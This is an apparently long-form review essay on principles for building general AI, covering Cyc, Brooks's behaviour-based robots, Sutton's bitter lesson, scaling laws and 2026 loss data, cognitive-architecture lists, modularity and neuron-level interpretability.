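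The resulting advice was to write down common sense by hand. Lenat had started doing this in 1984 with a project called Cyc. Its staff used formal logic to enter facts that reference books leave out because everyone knows them, such as that dead people stay dead. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected three stages. First, people would enter a broad base of knowledge. The system would then have enough knowledge to learn faster by reading than from facts people typed in, a point Lenat and Feigenbaum hoped to reach in the 1990s. Finally, it would do its own research to learn things people didn't know.

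Cyc never got past the first stage. By 2017 it held roughly 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million facts and rules, which had taken well over a thousand person-years to build. It had some commercial uses, but people still had to supply and check much of its knowledge. Meanwhile, language models acquired broad knowledge by predicting text, without a hand-built foundation.

This outcome counts against one of Lenat's main reasons for the project, the idea that a system must already know a lot in order to learn a lot. A neural network starts from random numbers and still learns a lot. It needs vastly more text than any person reads in a lifetime, but text turned out to be much cheaper than paying logicians to write knowledge by hand. The knowledge principle has held up better than that method of following it. A language model's breadth depends on how much it has absorbed, and Lenat and Feigenbaum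 were right that a few clever reasoning rules would not be enough.

### Brooks's case against representation

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the symbolic researchers' assumption that a machine should build an explicit description of the world and reason about it before acting. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better to "use the world as its own model", for example by looking for the wall when it needs to know where it is.

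Brooks argued partly from evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings well, but human reasoning appeared very soon afterwards by comparison. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once those abilities are in place, and that AI researchers had been working on the easy part.

Brooks told builders to start with a simple but complete robot in the real world and add one layer of behaviour at a time. In his robot Allen, the first layer kept it from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensing to action and ran all the time, and a higher layer could override a lower one. The robot had no central map or plan. Brooks expected that building more and more capable robots this way would eventually lead to human intelligence.

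Brooks's approach worked well for insect-like machines. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and cleaned floors without a map. The approach did not reach human intelligence, although Brooks's group spent about ten years on a humanoid robot called Cog. David Kirsh had predicted the difficulty in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991). A robot cannot sense facts that are elsewhere, in the past or only hypothetical, so planning a trip or considering an excuse requires some internal representation of them. Vacuum cleaners also ran into this limit, and from 2015 iRobot sold models that built maps, because a robot that remembers where it has been can clean a floor systematically.

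Brooks showed that a machine can do a surprising amount without an explicit model of the world, but he did not show that a generally intelligent machine could work without one. He also insisted on testing whole machines in real surroundings, which influenced later design principles for embodied robots.

### The bitter lesson

These principles were all about what a machine should contain or how much it should be able to do, but the most influential recent principle is about method. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over the same seventy years, general methods that use computation had been the most effective by a large margin.

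Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold over a three-year project, so a researcher who wants better results soon will add human knowledge about the problem. Over twenty years it grows about a thousandfold, and by then a method that can use the extra computation will have overtaken one that depends on what its designers knew. Sutton names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can keep using more computation.

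*The Bitter Lesson* supports its argument with four cases, beginning with chess and Go. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how strong players understand the game. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching about 200 million positions a second, which the essay says dismayed most of them. Go was harder because a player has around 250 legal moves per turn, and search alone plays poorly. Programmers spent decades encoding human ideas about territory and shape. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by combining search with learning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely from games against itself, and in 2017 it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

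The other two cases are about perception. In the 1970s the US Defense Department's research agency sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models, which needed much more computation, and in Sutton's account the statistical models won. In computer vision, researchers first looked for edges and simple solid shapes, then designed more elaborate visual features by hand. In 2012 a deep neural network called AlexNet learned its own features from about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Its error rate in a major contest was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up.

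Sutton sees the same sequence in each field. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then stalls, and eventually a rival approach overtakes them by using more computation. The lesson is bitter because the losing approach put human understanding at the centre.

The cases are less clear-cut than they appear in this summary. Deep Blue judged positions with thousands of features that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. AlphaGo Zero received the exact rules of Go, so it could play millions of practice games at no risk. A system that learns to treat patients or run a company has no such simulator, and more computation alone won't provide one. Sutton also picked his cases after knowing which methods had won, so they illustrate the pattern more than they test it.

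Sutton's second lesson is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things for themselves. This is close to Marr's suspicion that some problems have no clean theory, but Sutton adds a way around it. Even if nobody can write down a short theory of objects, a builder can still write a short program that learns about them.

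The bitter lesson applies widely as a design principle, yet it is specific enough to advise against projects like Cyc. It can be only partly tested. A builder can run a method at several sizes and see whether it improves with more computation, but small experiments can mislead. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In his made-up example, a design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times more computation. The lesson also gives no date by which a hand-built system that is ahead today should be overtaken.

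### Brooks's reply and Sutton's doubts

Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that the human contribution had moved rather than disappeared. People had designed the convolutional networks that recognised photographs, and had built in an assumption about position. For most problems, somebody still had to choose a suitable network and a way to train it. People also put knowledge into the training data when they collected and labelled it.

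Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had not learned colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under changing light. Brooks thinks that gathering enough pictures to teach it this ability would build in knowledge just as much as programming the ability directly.

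His other objections concern resources. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions or billions. The computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. The growth in computation per chip was slowing, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Chips designed for one kind of network could save power, but they would make it harder to change the network later. Brooks's own lesson is to count all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

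Later events have supported each of them on different points. As Sutton would expect, transformers have largely replaced convolutional networks. Progress has also continued despite the slowdown in individual chips, because companies bought many more chips and designers adapted them to neural networks. But only a few rich companies now carry out the largest training runs, and people do indeed still put much ingenuity into data.

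Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much that work matters. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took the publicly known way of building a language model and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were small and scored on fairly easy tests, so Davidson's warning applies. Some of the improvement also came from automatic filtering and from collecting more of the web, which Sutton could reasonably count as a general method. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that progress consists of adding computers to a fixed recipe.

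A reader commenting on Brooks's essay proposed a useful condition for built-in knowledge, which is that it should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. A convolutional network's assumption about position mostly meets this condition, but a hand-written theory of grammar or good chess often fails it because its author left out exceptions that matter.

Sutton has become unsure whether the most successful AI systems follow his lesson. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he agreed that language models clearly follow it in one way, since they use enormous amounts of computation. But they also take in huge amounts of human knowledge, because they learn by imitating text that people wrote. He expects them to reach the limits of that text and be surpassed by systems that pursue goals and learn from the results of their own actions. He and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project,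 made a similar case that year in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*.

On this view, language models are like hand-built chess programs. They look strong because of what people put into them, and systems that learn from experience will overtake them. The opposite view is that predicting text is a general learning method and the text is just its data. Both views fit the wording of the 2019 essay. This is a serious weakness in a principle meant to guide research, because builders who wanted to follow it in 2019 could have chosen either approach.

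### Scaling laws

Language model developers found a way to make part of the lesson precise. Before a model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, it goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to score these predictions. If the text reads "I really like chocolate", the score for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word after "I really like". A probability of 50% gives a score of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30, so lower is better. The average score across all the tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity.

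In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computation grow. For computation the curve is a power law,

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α,

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.05. With ten times as much computation, the loss falls by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times as much. The returns are small but predictable, so a developer can train several cheap models, fit the curve, and estimate how good an expensive one will be. Sutton's advice to use methods that improve with computation became a curve that a project could miss.

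The first scaling laws also led builders astray, and better measurements soon corrected them. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model and much less on more text. DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, was in keeping with that advice. Hoffmann and colleagues, also at DeepMind, tested the balance by training more than 400 models, and reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and text should grow together. They fitted the loss with the formula

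L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text.

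| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 60% | 67.5% |

The smaller model did better because Gopher's main problem was too little training text. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) later found errors in the fitted values but supported the advice to balance model size and data. The new recommendation replaced the 2020 one in only two years because both were stated in numbers.

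A scaling law holds for a particular model design, kind of training text and test text. Better designs or training text shift the curve, but the law doesn't help researchers find them. It also predicts loss rather than abilities. Researchers couldn't infer from a fall in loss from 1.99 to 1.94 that a model would answer seven or eight more questions in every hundred correctly.

### Parsimony and self-consistency

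Scaling laws don't explain why a network that predicts well should also be intelligent. In 2022, Yi Ma, Doris Tsao and Heung-Yeung Shum proposed an explanation based on two principles, parsimony and self-consistency. Parsimony concerns what a system should learn, which is the simple structure in its observations, stored as compactly as possible. Self-consistency concerns how it should learn, which is by continually reducing the difference between what it observes and what it can regenerate from its stored description.

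They give parsimony a formula. The coding rate R of a set of points is roughly the number of bits needed to record them to a given precision. For points in several categories, the system should maximise

ΔR = R(all points together) − average R(points within each category).

With pictures of cats and cars, this pushes the two groups far apart and packs the pictures within each group close together. To check self-consistency, the system encodes a picture as a short description, draws a new picture from that description, and encodes the new picture too. If the two descriptions differ, the system has lost something important. Because it compares the descriptions rather than the pictures, nobody has to specify which differences between the pictures matter.

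On this view, builders should derive a network from these objectives instead of finding a design by trial and error. Each layer should carry out one step of the calculation that improves ΔR, which should let people understand what the layer is for. Yaodong Yu, Ma and colleagues did this for a version of the objective in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). The network they derived looks much like a transformer, which is some evidence that the principles capture part of why transformers work. However, transformers already existed, and knowing the design in advance may have helped them derive it. The network classified images nearly as accurately as standard vision transformers. The leading laboratories have not reported building their main models this way, so the principles have so far been more useful for explaining an existing design than for replacing it.

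### The loss data of 2026

The idea that intelligence grows out of compression has also reached the largest AI companies. A model that predicts text well can compress it, because likely tokens need only short codes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that modern AI only appears to be a collection of specialised techniques, and that most of them harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. He proposes that companies should track progress by loss, and published OpenAI's own figures to support this.

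*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analyses the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own computer code that the models had not trained on. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. A Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

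A fixed power law does not predict this. If computation multiplies by the same factor every year, loss should fall a little less each year. So either OpenAI's use of computation grew much faster, or its recipe improved, or the measurement is misleading. The published chart does not show which, because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis, which a test of a scaling law would need.

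The steep part of the curve may have a fairly ordinary explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it succeeded, around March 2026, two years of accumulated research took effect at once. If so, the steep part includes some catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurement, since OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the period and the set of test code is small. He thinks the curve's shape is unlikely to be an artefact, but the available data don't rule it out.

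Anthropic's figures give some support to the explanation that recipes improved. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that McCandlish, now at Anthropic, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, often far less. Some of those models were among the most capable in the world. He added that people tend to overestimate how much computation the models took. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and the two companies used different test data.

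Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes current models capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, but Techkoll notes that two indexes of overall capability show no sudden change at that time.

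Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much improvement in capability is not reflected in loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed level of loss rose about half as fast as it did for the best such models overall. The uncertainty range is wide, from 35% to 75%, and Ivanov is not sure the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

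These results support Sutton's broad claim, since both pretraining and reinforcement learning are general methods that improve with more computation. They support Pachocki's claim that the other techniques mostly harness what the compressor has learned less well. If he were right, two models with the same loss should have had more similar scores, unless GPT-4o had a lot of ability that nobody had yet brought out. The results also partly support Sutton's doubts about language models. As he expected, learning from the results of their own attempts has become a major source of models' ability, but so far it has worked best in models that had first learned from human text.

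### Why some claims lasted

The failed proposals usually claimed both what a machine must be able to do and how it must do it. The claim about what it must do often held up. Search is still useful, but hand-written heuristics have mostly given way to learned ones. Broad knowledge turned out to be as important as Lenat and Feigenbaum believed, but almost none of the knowledge in language models was entered as logical statements. Brooks was right that machines can act well without a detailed description of the world, but wrong to expect that this approach could take them all the way to human intelligence.

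A method's success also depended on how much human labour it needed. Cyc grew with the number of people writing rules, while search and learning grew with the supply of computers, which increased much faster. An idea that was wrong in some details but easy to scale could do better than a careful idea for which each improvement took an expert a week.

Precise claims were sometimes wrong, but people found the errors sooner. Chinchilla overturned the earlier advice on model size within two years. Cyc continued for decades, partly because people had not agreed on what result would show that common sense could not be entered by hand. Ashby's law has lasted because it covers only what follows from its stated assumption, which is also why it gives builders so little help.

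A principle's survival so far does not prove it right. In the early 1980s companies were investing heavily in expert systems, and the knowledge principle looked about as secure as the bitter lesson does now. Sutton's essay is only seven years old, and companies have been able to buy more computation every year since it was published. If that ended, developers would again have a good reason to build their own knowledge into their systems.

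## Principles about the parts of a system

Component-level principles list the parts a general intelligence needs, such as a memory or a planner. They leave builders free to decide how each part works, which is where most of the earlier proposals went wrong.

The argument for such lists has three premises:

1. General intelligence divides into distinct functions, such as perceiving, remembering and planning.
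2. Builders can give each function a stable interface, which is a fixed form for exchanging information with the other functions.
3. If builders prove that a part has some property, the part still has it after they join it to the others.

If all three premises are true, separate teams can build, test and replace parts without redesigning the rest of the system. Each premise has serious critics, but a good general argument also supports building complicated things out of parts.

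### Near-decomposability and the two watchmakers

Herbert Simon made that argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora puts ten parts together into a subassembly that holds together by itself, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each of Hora's watches therefore takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies of ten pieces each.

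Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of an interruption at each step. The chance of completing *n* steps in a row is then 0.99*ⁿ*, and the average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of *n* pieces, including all the failed attempts, is

(1 / 0.99*ⁿ* − 1) / 0.01.

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in each assembly | 1,000 | 10 |
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Chance of finishing an assembly without interruption | 0.004% | 90% |
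| Average steps per assembly | 2.3 million | 10.6 |
| Average steps per watch | 2.3 million | 1,174 |
| Time per watch at one step a minute, without breaks | 4.4 years | 20 hours |

Hora is about 2,000 times faster than Tempus, though Simon's rougher calculation gave about 4,000. Hora never loses more than nine pieces of work to an interruption, while Tempus can lose 999. Simon concluded that complicated things, whether people build them or they evolve, are much more likely to arise if they have stable intermediate forms.

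Simon also defined nearly decomposable systems, in which the interactions inside each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts. His example is heat in a building with thick walls between the rooms. A heater warms its own room within an hour, while the room next door hardly changes. By the next day the second room is warmer too, but predicting its temperature requires only the average temperature of the first room, not the position of the heater. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and responds only to the overall state of the others in the long run, which makes a simple interface between parts possible.

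The story shows why a builder should use stable subassemblies if they exist, but it doesn't show that intelligence has any. Neural network training avoids Tempus's problem by adjusting all the parameters a little at a time while engineers save copies, so an interruption destroys only the work done since the last copy. A network can therefore become extremely complicated without stable subassemblies.

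People who write software by hand are more like the watchmakers. In *Omega*, Özkural (2018) proposed a modular architecture with eight languages for representing problems and six classes of neural network. He favours modules because they make a system easier to scale and extend, and argues that starting from a general architecture is at least better software engineering. These are reasons to build with modules, but a general intelligence could exist without them.

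### Four lists of required parts

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind, showing its main parts and how they connect. Researchers have proposed dozens, and four proposals give a fair idea of how much they agree. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) describes a small number of "foundational functional components". *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2009) proposes that every general intelligence with feasible computing resources needs several kinds of memory that help one another. In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom look for common ground between three existing architectures, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) sets out six modules.

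| Proposal | Required parts | How the parts work together |
|---|---|---|
| Voss | Senses, a store of knowledge, adaptive outputs, and control over which inputs to process | One network holds all knowledge and skills |
| Goertzel | Memories for facts, skills, experiences, attention and goals, each with its own way of creating knowledge | Each learning process helps the others when they get stuck |
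| Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom | Perception, working memory, long-term memory for facts, long-term memory for skills, and motor control | The parts communicate mainly through working memory, in cycles of about 50 milliseconds |
| LeCun | Perception, a world model, a cost module, an actor, short-term memory and a configurator | The actor looks for actions with a low predicted cost, and the configurator adjusts the other modules to suit the task |

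Goertzel calls the mutual help between memories cognitive synergy. It is meant to avoid combinatorial explosions, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for a system to search. Suppose a robot has to make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, with ten steps to take and 20 possible actions at each step. There are about 10 trillion possible sequences. If the robot plans using its knowledge of facts, such as that people keep eggs in the fridge, and its memory of experiences, such as making an omelette somewhere else, it may have to consider only two actions at each step, which leaves 1,024 sequences.

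All four proposals include some way of taking in information, keeping it and acting on it. These abilities nearly define an agent that can learn, so the shared list applies widely but has very little content. The proposals differ on almost everything that would help a builder choose a design. Voss puts facts and skills in one network, while the standard model keeps them apart. LeCun makes the world model a separate module, which the standard model lacks. Goertzel treats attention as a kind of memory, Voss treats it as part of controlling the senses, and LeCun assigns it mostly to the configurator.

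The standard model has the best evidence. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) compared it with six other proposed layouts of the brain, using scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. The standard model best explained how brain regions influenced one another for every kind of task. But it is intended only for humanlike minds, and the agreement between the three architectures is not very independent, since Laird and Rosenbloom had worked together on Soar.

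The other proposals rely more on argument. Voss described a working prototype but left out some of the algorithms because they were proprietary. He planned to reach roughly animal-level ability first and add language later, but language models have since become very general in nearly the opposite order. Goertzel argued that the simplest goals and environments for a social, embodied agent are those it can easily communicate to others, and that this leads to separate kinds of memory. His team had used a partial version of the design to control virtual pets and draw conclusions from text. LeCun's paper reported no experiments and left open how the configurator would learn to break a task into steps. Part of the design has since worked. In 2025 a team at Meta that included LeCun trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings.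 Robot arms could then use it to plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. This is good evidence that a separate world model can be useful, but it doesn't show that a general intelligence needs one, or that it needs LeCun's other five modules.

Today's language models are a counterexample to some of the stricter lists, because they keep facts and skills in the same parameters. This may be why they are bad at storing new information for the long term, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero. If so, separate memories would be a promising way to fix that weakness, but this wouldn't show that every general intelligence must have them.

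### Abilities that run through the whole system

Thórisson and Nivel, in *Holistic Intelligence* (2009), object that some abilities, which they call "transversal", do not belong to any one part. Their examples are attention, general learning and a sense of time. A household robot that does the dishes, the laundry and the cooking also has to notice when the cat jumps into the washing machine. Dealing with the cat means interrupting one task, recognising an event nobody planned for, judging its urgency and recalling the relevant facts. A separate module for each chore would not be enough, and an attention module added afterwards would need access to all the others.

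Thórisson and Nivel make a similar argument about time. If a person needs cash for the babysitter, the bank's closing time affects how long to plan, which route to take and whether to stop to talk. A clock is easy to build as a separate part, but the deadline changes what nearly every other part must do. They therefore want builders to replace fixed components with processes that the system creates and removes as needed.

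This is a strong objection to the idea that each function needs its own part, but a much weaker one to the idea that intelligence has distinct functions at all, since Thórisson and Nivel list three of them. A function can also affect a whole system and still be a separate part. An operating system's scheduler, for example, affects every program on the machine by deciding which runs next, yet engineers can write and replace it separately. The transformer, by contrast, has an attention mechanism in every layer. Its builders included attention throughout the network from the start, as Thórisson and Nivel recommended, but they did so by repeating one simple component many times.

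Thórisson and Nivel also predicted that the difficulty of integrating hand-built modules would soon stop progress. The most general systems did come from training rather than from assembling modules, but not from the kind of architecture they had in mind.

Giving the functions stable interfaces is also hard. Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, points out that researchers have no agreed way to organise even the brain's functions. One theory arranges them in four levels, from sensing and movement up to interpreting other people's intentions. Other theories treat them as independent subsystems with no hierarchy. Builders who follow different theories will draw different boundaries between functions, and so will need different interfaces. Kurshan expects that engineers may have to completely redesign existing vision, speech and movement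 systems to combine them, and argues for many AGI architectures suited to different uses instead of a universal one.

Cognitive synergy makes simple interfaces even harder to achieve. Goertzel (2021) explains in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that learning processes must share their intermediate states to help one another when they get stuck. In the omelette example, the planner has to share where it is stuck while it is still working, because its final answer would come too late. Goertzel proposes that all the processes use a common way of representing knowledge. This shared representation is a very wide interface, and changing it would affect every process. The more often the parts need each other's unfinished work, the less the system resembles Simon's building with thick walls.

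### Joining parts that affect one another

Builders can run into trouble even when a system's parts are clearly separate and the interface is simple. Suppose a heating controller reads a thermometer once an hour and changes the room's temperature by 1.2 times the error. If the room is 1 degree too cold, the controller warms it by 1.2 degrees, which leaves it 0.2 degrees too warm. An hour later the error is 0.04 degrees, and it keeps shrinking. One can prove that this controller always settles on the right temperature.

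If two of these controllers share a room, together they warm it by 2.4 degrees, leaving it 1.4 degrees too warm. An hour later it is 1.96 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. The proof about each controller was correct, but its conclusion is false for the pair because each one changes the temperature that the other will read.

Engineers usually prevent this by separating what the parts act on, for example by giving each controller its own room. Tyler Cody and colleagues (2022) argue in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* that this method may not work for AI. An AI system affects its environment and, through it, its own later inputs. Builders therefore cannot simply assume that its inputs are independent of its outputs, yet the usual rules for combining components depend on that assumption. For instance, a program that answers a company's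 email may do well in tests on last year's messages, but once it starts answering, customers write different messages, partly in response to its replies.

Voss's design requires a general intelligence to control which data it takes in and to adjust its own internal settings, including how fast it learns. So a test of its memory with inputs chosen by engineers would be poor evidence of how the memory performs with inputs the system chooses.

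It is still possible to prove things about combined systems that have feedback. The small-gain theorem in control engineering is roughly that a loop of stable parts remains stable if a disturbance gets weaker each time it goes around the loop. The two controllers fail because each disturbance comes back 1.4 times as large. So parts can keep their properties when joined, but the builder needs a limit on how strongly the parts and their surroundings affect one another. Engineers can measure the strength of these effects for a room, but for an AGI they would need a limit that also holds in surroundings they have never seen.

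Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence* (2017), write that ten processes may work together very well even though no five of them do. If so, a builder who has finished half of the system might see no sign of intelligence and have no way to tell a bad design from an incomplete one. Hora's advantage would also disappear, because it depended on subassemblies that hold together by themselves. Goertzel's principle may still be true, but builders would find it very difficult to check before finishing the whole system. In 2021 Goertzel accepted that no theory yet guides AGI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design.

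### Parts that nobody designed

Perhaps the simplest objection to lists of parts is that the most general systems so far don't seem to have the parts on any list. Engineers choose a network's layers and connections, but training determines what each piece does. Until recently, most researchers also thought trained networks were too tangled to have natural parts. A network consists of neurons, units that each produce a single number called an activation. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example, in an image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to store unrelated concepts.

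In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, now rejects this explanation, although he helped discover the original examples. He retrained InceptionV1 with newer design features but the same size and training data, and found that people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer, where almost none had made sense before. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

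Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his conclusions a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models.

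In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the Bible. In both cases it made the model more likely to say "John", because the answers involved John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a single fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

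In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with Cammarata to study another Qwen model. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised blocks at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of what a neuron does predicted with 95% accuracy whether it would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which is a fairly easy test. The researchers also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

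These small parts also have practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also found that adding a neuron's output to a model's calculations changed the model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training.

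A large network can be complex even if each of its neurons is readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one step of the largest model therefore involves about twenty times as many neurons as explaining one step of the smallest.

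Interpretability methods can also find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which careless statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper reports that many methods, even some that intervene on a network to see what changes, can give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random settings. A good test of the neuron findings would be to run the same methods on untrained networks and see how much clearer the results are for trained ones.

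If the findings hold up, they counter the claim that training produces only a tangle. They also provide some evidence of a stable interface that nobody designed. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared set of numbers called the residual stream, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the neurons may be fairly clean while the residual stream is still compressed, because many more concepts have to share the stream. If so, the neurons would be easier to interpret than the stream that connects them.

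But the four lists describe a handful of large parts, such as a memory or a planner, while the neuron studies describe hundreds of thousands of tiny ones, such as a neuron for "John". To support the component view, researchers would also have to find groups of neurons that interact strongly with one another and weakly with the rest, as Simon's definition requires, and then show that those groups correspond to functions on one of the lists. Some researchers have become less interested in breaking networks down completely into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on decomposing networks into understandable components, but now gives more attention to immediate safety problems and to describing models at other levels.

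### What a proof of necessary parts would need

The brain and existing AI systems can show that certain parts are useful, but only a more general argument could show that every general intelligence must have them. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) hope to eventually provide one using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine and how one structure translates into another. Their framework describes an architecture in three layers.

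- The syntax specifies which modules exist and how builders may connect them. On a car assembly line, workers cannot fit a wheel before the axle is in place.
- The knowledge layer specifies what kinds of knowledge the system can hold and how it can change them. This includes the different ways of carrying out a step, such as tightening the wheel bolts by hand or with a robot.
- The constraints are conditions that any working version must meet.

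An agent is one implementation that satisfies all three. The framework also allows translations between architectures, so researchers can compare designs that use different vocabularies. For example, de los Riscos and colleagues expect to prove that removing the explicit information about causes from causal reinforcement learning leaves ordinary reinforcement learning.

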